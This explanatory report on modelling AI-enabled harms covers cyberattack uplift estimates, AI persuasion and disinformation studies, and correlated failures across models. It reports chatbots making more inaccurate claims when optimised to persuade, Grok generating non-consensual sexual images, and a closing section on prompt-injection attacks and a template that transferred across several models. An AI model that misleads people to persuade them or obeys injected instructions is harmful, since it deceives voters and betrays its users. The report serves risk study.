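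No single factor dominated. The team compared the factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and calculating each factor's share of the total change. In the invented example, the success probabilities account for 37% of the increase, the number of attempts for 34%, the number of groups for 20% and the damage for 9%. In the nine real models, the order varied by scenario, but attempts per actor never came first. The simulated experts gave reasons for this that have little to do with technology, such as the risk of attracting the police.

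The human experts had similar doubts about whether AI would bring in many new ransomware criminals. Some said the main obstacle is getting into an established gang. LockBit, one of the best known, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. But the experts thought AI could greatly shorten the slowest technical work, which is finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. They expected a model that could solve only the easier benchmark tasks to add almost nothing to an attacker's chance of getting into a victim's network. Some thought a model that could solve the harder tasks could make success almost certain.

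The human experts estimated a much larger overall increase in harm than the simulated experts did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so if a simulated expert put all three quantities 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure.

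This disagreement matters because eight of the nine results depend on simulated experts alone. If the same pattern holds in those scenarios, the published increases are too small, but nobody knows whether the humans were right. One human's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer them for other experts to criticise. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the dollar amounts, although they too come mostly from one language model.

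### Models have outgrown the scores

The results for October 2025 are based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and OpenAI o3's score of 12.5% on BountyBench. The BountyBench score was already out of date because the public ranking did not yet include newer models.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra showed that AI models have since far surpassed both systems. Those results don't convert directly into Cybench or BountyBench scores, but today's best models are probably much closer to the team's other setting, in which AI reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. The nine risk models' estimates of harm were generally much higher in that setting.

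The method stops working once an AI model can solve every task, because the formula then gives the same answer for that model and all its successors, however much better they are. SaferAI would need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates, and the first round took months for a single scenario.

### Thresholds as probabilities

Companies and regulators have to decide how much harm is too much, as well as estimate it. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks are rarely so definite. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most use vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" and treat each threshold as yes-or-no. Many also compare a new model only with existing AI, so they can miss a gradual increase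 in danger. The coding company Magic set a more precise threshold, which included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs.

The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes to state thresholds as probabilities and track them with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain factors, joined by arrows that show which factors influence which. Each factor has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the factors that feed into it. When new evidence arrives about one factor, software updates the others using Bayes' rule:

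P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ P(E)

For example, suppose experts initially give a 20% probability to the claim that a new model can write exploits as well as a specialist. Suppose also that the model would pass a demanding test 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. With these invented numbers, the overall chance of a pass is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 24%. If the model passes, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67%.

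The update also changes the estimated chance of harm. Suppose the chance of more than $1 billion in yearly damage is 40% if C is true and 5% if it is false. The test then raises the overall chance from 12% to about 28%. A regulator who had set the limit at 25% would know that the model had exceeded it and which piece of evidence was responsible.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each follows one type of attack and estimates the losses from it. The Berkeley proposal focuses on whether AI has crossed a threshold and represents defences separately in the diagram. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in automated AI messages, the same share as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. This result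 is useful evidence for a factor such as how convincing the messages are. They also cite a fourfold rise in recorded phishing attacks between 2020 and 2025, which is weaker evidence because the count does not separate AI's contribution from other causes.

The arrows in these networks cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of dependencies. A factor that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs 4⁵, or 1,024, sets of probabilities. Whether the limit should be 25% or 2.5% depends on how much risk a society will accept, which no calculation can decide.

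### Benchmarks as stand-ins

Both approaches use benchmark scores as a proxy for what criminals could do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that benchmarks are good evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence of how likely or harmful its use would be. Several of its authors helped develop the two approaches, so they are partly criticising their own work.

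In the SaferAI results, for example, the largest increase from the AI of October 2025 was in the amateur's email fraud, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion. The simulated experts had to use a model's skill at technical puzzles to guess how well it would write a deceptive email. Their conclusion may be right, since the phishing experiment supports it, but the benchmarks provide little evidence for it.

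Turning a score into a single "hardest task" loses information too. On BountyBench, o3 solved five tasks, which the team's difficulty ranking placed 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. But o3 failed 12 of those 14 and solved three tasks ranked much harder. The ranking came mainly from a language model's judgement, and o3's results suggest that this judgement was poor.

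### Full access, passive defenders and old data

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has an AI model with no working safeguards. Some attackers can bypass safeguards or use an open-weight model, but the strongest models are usually not open-weight. If the groups in the invented example had only a 30% chance of getting unrestricted access, the expected harm would be 0.7 × $120 million + 0.3 × $907 million, or about $356 million, which is about three times the baseline instead of seven and a half. The $907 million figure is therefore best read as a forecast for when criminals can freely use a model that good, which may be months after its release.

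The models also assume that defences don't change. The SaferAI team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and the NCSC expects the same in the short term. Over a year or more, the assumption is hard to justify, because defenders will adopt AI too. If faster patching halved the chance of getting in and better monitoring halved the chance of spreading, the $907 million would fall to about $227 million, which is still nearly twice the baseline.

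Many of the baseline's figures are two or three years old, and they come from a field in which victims hide attacks and criminals publicise only their successes. The team wanted old data to describe a world without useful AI, but that period wasn't quite free of it, since GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. As AI spreads into ordinary criminal work, fewer attacks will happen without it, so clean comparisons will become rarer.

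Errors in the baseline affect the dollar figures more than the ratio. If there were 200 groups instead of 100, and AI still increased their number by half, both totals would double and the harm would still grow 7.56 times. But a ratio cannot measure the effect of AI on an entirely new kind of attack. Amateurs do not currently sabotage the control systems of uranium plants, so the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it would still be zero even if AI made such attacks possible.

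### Linked steps and rare disasters

An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others, which raises the average chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of success at each of four steps is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If the steps vary independently, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If they are all high or all low together, it is (0.4⁴ + 0.8⁴) ÷ 2, or 22%. SaferAI's method captures part of this link by estimating all the steps for the same level of AI capability. It does not capture the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that worked more often. Modelling every such link takes a lot of work, because ten factors form 45 pairs.

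Rare disasters are probably a more serious omission. If 999 of 1,000 attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion, that one attack accounts for about half of the expected harm. Experts asked for a typical value and a plausible range could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately. This matters particularly when many victims share a weakness, because a single exploit could then cause a very large loss.

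### Checking a model against events

Models of AI-enabled disasters can't be checked against past records, as flood models can, because the disasters that concern regulators have not happened. Ordinary cybercrime offers a partial test. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. Jackson and colleagues warn that even this test is difficult because published loss estimates vary so much between sources.

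Researchers can also test one step at a time. In a controlled trial, some novice hackers would attempt a task with an AI model and others without it, and the difference in success rates would replace one of the experts' guesses. Such trials cannot cover state hackers attacking a weapons maker, and their results soon go out of date. They would work well for the smaller criminal groups, about which the human and simulated experts disagreed widely.

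The workshop's participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but both show that faster patching prevents more of it than staff training does, and a company could act on that result. A regulator who wants assurance that harm will stay below a limit needs much stronger evidence. Nine scenarios cover only some of the ways to attack, so even if every number in them were correct, their total would be a minimum estimate of the harm.

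## Large-scale disinformation

A disinformation campaign is a chain of steps, much like a cyberattack. The people behind it have to produce content, tailor it to an audience, run accounts that post it, get real people to see it, and change those people's beliefs and, usually, their behavior. AI has made the first three steps much cheaper. In experiments it is also good at changing beliefs, at least among people who agree to talk to it. Getting real people to see the content is still hard, and many known campaigns have failed at that step.

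The EU Code's category of harmful manipulation is wider than disinformation, because a campaign can also distort people's beliefs with true statements. For example, a chatbot could mislead a million voters without saying anything false, by telling them about every promise one candidate had broken and none of the other's. Other cases combine true and false material. In 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts. He had written the posts, but PolitiFact pointed out that the clips of him reading them were fake.

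### Where AI saves work

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What still limits the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | Writing, translation, images, video | Very little |
| Tailoring it | A separate version for each group or person | Tailoring adds little persuasion |
| Running accounts | Invented people who post and reply at all hours | Platforms find and remove accounts |
| Getting it seen | Trying many versions to see which spread | People's attention |
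| Changing beliefs | Long conversations full of facts | People have to take part, and the effect fades |
| Changing behaviour | Personal appeals to vote or give money | Habit and loyalty |

The later steps multiply, as they do in a cyberattack:

votes changed = people reached × share who pay attention × share of those who change their vote

In an example with invented numbers, a campaign's posts reach 500,000 voters, 10% of them pay attention, and 1% of those change their vote, which makes 500 changed votes. If AI lets the campaign write ten times as many posts but the same people see them, the total may hardly change. If AI doubles the share who change their vote, the total rises to 1,000. If AI helps the campaign reach ten times as many people, the total rises to 5,000.

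### Producing content

Russia's operation during the 2016 US election illustrates how much work disinformation took before language models. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, through 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is about two and a half items per person per week, and a language model can write that many short posts in a minute.

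The best evidence on production comes from a real campaign that switched to AI partway through. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. At first its operators mostly copied articles from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September 2023 they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media to fit a chosen slant. The date is known because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes about its instructions with the articles.

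Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as in the busier part of the earlier period. This comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, when the site was unusually quiet, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

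The earlier articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey suggests only that AI rewriting was about as good as plagiarism. It provides little evidence of how AI rewriting compares with the work of a skilled propagandist. The operators may also have changed other things in September 2023, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge.

They also report that the site's topics became more varied, using a measure called entropy:

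H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. H is zero for an article about one topic and grows as the article mixes more of them. The average H rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, H measures variety within each article, so a site that published one article only about guns and another only about taxes would still score zero. The wider range of outlets that DC Weekly drew on is better evidence that AI broadened its coverage.

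Most of this material was cover for the site's real purpose, which was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. AI made the cover easier to produce, but the study does not show that AI made the yacht story more successful.

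### Tailoring content and running accounts

Campaigns have long wanted to send each voter a different message, but people had to profile the voters and write the messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* suggests that language models may soon remove the need for this labour. However, tailoring messages may not make them much more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In a set of British experiments, described below, the average gain from personalisation was 0.43 percentage points.

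Propagandists may gain more from varying the wording of a message than from tailoring it to each reader. People tend to believe a claim more after they have seen it several times, so campaigns post the same message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls "CopyPasta". Platforms can easily find identical posts, but a model can reword each one so that they look like the opinions of different people.

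General-purpose AI can also generate fake personas. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets published some of this work. Publication in a real newspaper helps disinformation get seen because the newspaper already has readers.

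### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

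They varied several features of the chatbots:

- Talking worked better than reading. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction, but an experiment of this size can detect differences of a few points reliably.
- Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation.
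- Instructing a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.
- Extra training for persuasion helped most with open models. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction.

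The extra training is the most worrying of these for misuse. It raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot that no provider monitors.

The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average setting. This would raise the number of false claims per conversation from about 0.9 to 6.6.

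The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that David Rand, a senior author, thinks a chatbot that needs more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones. A campaign could therefore spread many falsehoods without intending to, by choosing whichever chatbot changes the most minds.

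### Conversations with voters

In a study published in *Nature* the same week, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 people in the United States talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

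The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes the larger effect as roughly four times that of traditional political advertisements. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States, perhaps because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

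A move of 3.9 points on such a scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides, since somebody who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for the same candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade for a living, using 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.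 Speed and volume therefore seem to explain most of the AI's lead.

AI also changed behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Deciding how many pence to donate straight after a chat is very different from deciding how to vote, but it involves real money, unlike a survey answer.

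When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. An election campaign using these methods would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them. It would also have to find voters willing to discuss politics with a machine, without being paid, for about 14 minutes, the median in these experiments.

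### Faking public agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that "swarms" of AI agents could create the impression that many people already agree with a view. A propagandist who can do this may not need to argue for the view. The paper defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

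Their argument starts from the way people treat one another's reports as evidence. A claim reasonably carries more weight when ten strangers report it independently than when one does. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten reports multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability to 87%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the reports count as at most one independent report, and the probability should be no higher than 14%. A reader who doesn't know this will still arrive at 87%, by reasoning soundly from a wrong count of the people speaking.

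Older networks of fake accounts tried the same thing, but they posted identical text at the same times, and platforms learned to look for that. A swarm could join a gardening group and talk about gardening for months before mentioning an election. It could also test thousands of messages and repeat those that get a response. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could make opposing communities believe that a majority supports some position, or drive journalists and politicians out of public life through abuse that looks spontaneous.

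Much of this is a forecast, in which the harms depend on how platforms are designed and run. Models can already hold a conversation, remember a persona and coordinate with other agents. It is less certain that a swarm combining these abilities could win the trust of real communities. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the 2026 US midterm elections drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

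### The case that supply is not the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think fears about AI and misinformation are exaggerated, because demand and attention limit misinformation more than supply does. There was already more false content online than anyone could read. If most people see little of it, and those who seek it out already agree with it, a tenfold increase in supply will change few minds.

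The record of past campaigns supports them. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users in 2016, but that figure doesn't measure how much each person saw or whether they cared. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's content, and the study that Schroeder and colleagues cite found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Doppelganger, a later and very persistent Russian operation, experimented with AI, but Meta saw little sign that real users were spreading the operation's fake news outlets, according to CyberScoop. PolitiFact found that people who wanted to mislead voters in the 2024 US election still relied mostly on older methods, such as real pictures with false captions. Vargiu and Nai write that, on a realistic estimate, even legitimate political advertising, which has large budgets and no need to hide, shifts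 vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Schroeder and colleagues read the 2016 case differently. They think the Russian operation was limited by the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes. They also point out that the operation aimed to spread distrust as well, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. The disagreement is largely about what held the campaign back. If it was labour, AI should make the next campaign much more effective, but if too few people were interested, AI will mostly produce more unread posts. The campaigns of the past few years favour the second explanation, since several used AI and still failed to find an audience.

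The sceptics' case has two gaps, though. First, averages over millions of voters can miss influence on a few powerful people. Hardly any Americans read DC Weekly, but some members of Congress repeated its story about the yachts. Second, people now go to chatbots by choice. In a survey described in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Whoever controls a popular chatbot already has an audience, but an outside propagandist would have to influence the chatbot indirectly, for example through the web pages it reads or its training data.

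### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms of November 2026 were the first big test with current AI tools. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-made or AI-altered advertisements by May. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to 164 in September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By the last weekend before the vote, the project had counted close to 300. Spending on them had passed $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 election. These are undercounts, because the project relies on news reports, disclaimers and its own staff noticing something odd.

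More than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Talarico won his race, and Abdul El-Sayed won his in Michigan after one video showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Strategists thought many of the ads were too absurd to work.

These results show that AI advertisements did not outweigh every other factor, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. Nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. A party that expects to lose may also spend more on attacks, which would make the advertisements look useless even if they won some votes. Many of the advertisements, such as the one showing the candidate climbing into a Trojan horse, were also not disinformation in the strict sense, because nobody expected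 voters to take them literally.

Foreign interference in the US midterms seems to have been small. CNA reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to sway voters, with little apparent effect, though some operations may come to light later. OpenAI and Anthropic set up election "war rooms". Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that OpenAI had disrupted two foreign campaigns in October but had not at that point disclosed any aimed specifically at the midterms.

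Such threat reports are useful because a provider can see what a propagandist asks for before anything appears online. But each company sees only the use of its own models and decides for itself what to publish. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in any of these reports.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

The effects that matter in politics are often too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. To compare vote shares in two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly:

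n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (2.8 ÷ d)²

Here p is the share who vote for the candidate. If p is 50%, each group needs about 4,400 people when d is 3 percentage points and about 157,000 when d is half a point. In a state where 5 million people vote, half a point is 25,000 votes, which can decide a close race. A study with 10,000 participants could therefore fail to detect an effect even if a campaign had changed the result.

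Studies outside the laboratory usually lack a proper control group. People who see a false story differ from those who don't, often because they went looking for it. People also talk to each other, so a story can influence someone who never saw the original post. Researchers need platforms' data to trace this, but platforms often don't share it.

Effects on trust are even harder to measure. Several experts told CNA that the real harm of the 2026 campaigns may lie in deeper divisions and lost trust. That is a plausible judgement, but nobody has measured it. Trust in institutions had been falling for years before language models, for many reasons. Warnings about disinformation may also lower it. Schroeder and colleagues note that some propagandists may welcome exposure, because the news that fake accounts are everywhere makes people doubt real ones. If a survey found less trust after an election,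 researchers could not easily separate the effect of the disinformation campaign from the effect of its coverage.

### Labels and provenance marks

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most often requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). There is no federal rule. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that the Talarico video carried the words "AI generated" in lettering that was easy to miss. Much other AI material carried no label.

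Even a clear label may do little to make AI-generated messages less persuasive. The participants in both of the 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them anyway. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A label that reveals a motive, such as "paid for by the other party", could work better than "made with AI". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

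Labelling also rests on the assumption that makers want to hide their use of AI. *Generative Propaganda* found in interviews that people who make political content in India often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce their legal risk. They wanted to persuade people and did not need to fool them about where a picture came from to do so.

A provenance mark is a signal that a program can read, such as a faint pattern hidden in an image or a signed record attached to the file. It can work well for identifying a provider's own output. PolitiFact reports that Google's Gemini recognised that an image posted by the governor of Texas had been made or edited mostly with Google's AI. But according to Ahmed, in tests the Brennan Center for Justice ran between February and August 2026, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.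 The same chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories.

Propagandists can also avoid marks by using a model that doesn't add them. Marks show how someone made a picture but not whether its message is true, so an authentic photograph with a false caption would pass every check.

### Finding accounts and enforcing rules

Platforms can look for suspicious behaviour instead of judging content. If 500 accounts post similar messages within seconds of each other, they are probably not independent. Looking at behaviour avoids arguments about what is true and works against both disinformation and messages that are true but one-sided. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detection continuously and let outsiders audit it. They expect attackers to adapt, so the realistic aim is to make a campaign more expensive and more likely to be caught. A detector strict enough to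 catch a carefully disguised campaign would also flag some real protest movements, because their members often post similar things at the same time.

A disinformation campaign's results depend heavily on whether platforms act. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports on researchers who followed Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that used free AI tools. They found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while X had taken minimal action. Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that help them sell advertising.

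Platforms have weakened their content rules just as disinformation has become cheaper to produce. Meta and X label some AI-generated material, but both have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. Meta and other platforms have also cut the teams that police election falsehoods, under pressure from Republicans who accused them of censoring conservatives, Myers reports. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned critic, told The Standard that propagandists can change each post slightly until some versions get past moderation. Election officials have to answer the falsehoods that remain, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that these officials need more money, expertise and contact with AI companies to do so.

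Requiring users to prove that they are human would make large swarms much more expensive. It would also exclude people without identity documents and could expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post under a false name, with repeated checks because criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also propose action against companies that sell fake followers and ready-made influence campaigns, which would raise costs for propagandists whether or not they use AI.

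## How failures spread and how the threats combine

A fault in one AI product usually harms only that product's users. It can become systemic when many organisations depend on the same component, when different models share a weakness, or when one system passes the damage on to the next. An estimate that only adds up victims can miss all three of these possibilities.

### One thousand organisations

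Suppose 1,000 organisations each face a 1% chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, about 10 organisations will be broken into, and the chance of 20 or more victims is about 0.3%. Now suppose the organisations all rely on one component, such as the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing this year and exposing all of them. The expected number of victims is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 1,000.

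The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of victims typically strays from the average, shows the difference:

standard deviation = √( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

Here n is the number of organisations, p is the chance of a break-in at each, and ρ is the correlation between break-ins at any two of them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The result is about 3 victims if the organisations are independent and about 99 if they share the component. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in practice, raises the result from 3 to 10.

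Expected harm does not show the difference between a shared component and independent break-ins if the analyst assumes that every victim adds the same amount of harm. When ten hospitals lose their computers, they can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but they can't do that when every hospital has lost its computers. If damage grew with the square of the number of victims, the shared component would cause about 91 times as much expected damage as the independent break-ins.

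Sharing a component can still make sense for each organisation, because one with thousands of users is often better maintained. If that cut its chance of failure to 0.1%, the expected number of victims would fall from 10 to 1, but the rare failure would still hit everyone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this problem, "algorithmic monoculture", to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everybody uses it, because they all make the same errors.

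### Four levels of spread

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- Single model: many organisations use one model, so its faults appear everywhere at once. A biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- Several models: different models fail in the same way because they have similar training data or designs. Trading models might all sell during a crisis and make it worse.
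- Model with platform: a platform spreads what a model produces. The chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people without their consent, on a large scale, on the social network X.
- Model with institution: a government, bank or police force builds a model into its decisions. A system that predicts crime from biased records can direct more policing at the same groups.

One case can belong to several levels. The Grok case, for example, involved both a single model and a platform. The example of the 1,000 organisations also fits the institutional level poorly, because institutional harms tend to build up slowly, without a sudden collapse that would alert anyone. If police patrol an area more heavily because crime is predicted there, they record more crime, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

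To judge whether a failure is systemic, Hacker and colleagues look at its scale, whether it causes collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, whether people can reverse it, and whether complex connections make it spread unpredictably.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several providers may protect a company less than it hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

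Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This weakens the case for expecting better models to be safer in combination.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. The 20% does not measure unfair exclusion, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and every firm had the same job description. But the simulation does show that applying to 20 firms can give an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

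*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by two-thirds if the errors are independent, but by only about 15% if their correlation is 0.77.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. On a difficult question with one plausible wrong answer, many models would choose that answer even if they had nothing in common, so random guessing is too low a baseline.

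Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter test. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated how often the two should agree, using the other 36 models' answers to the same questions. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their answers together. If adding the second text barely enlarges the compressed file, the texts share many patterns. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than expected, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help somewhat, but it doesn't make their failures independent. These tests measured wrong answers, though, and two models that make different factual mistakes could still be vulnerable to the same attack.

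### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether prompt injection attacks that work on one model also work on others, using 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

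A company with a strong model is therefore fairly safe from attacks developed against weak ones, while an attack that succeeds against the strong model threatens almost everyone. But the estimate is based on only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt what worked on one model to another. The same competition produced a template that needed only small changes to succeed in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant submitted all 63 versions of it.

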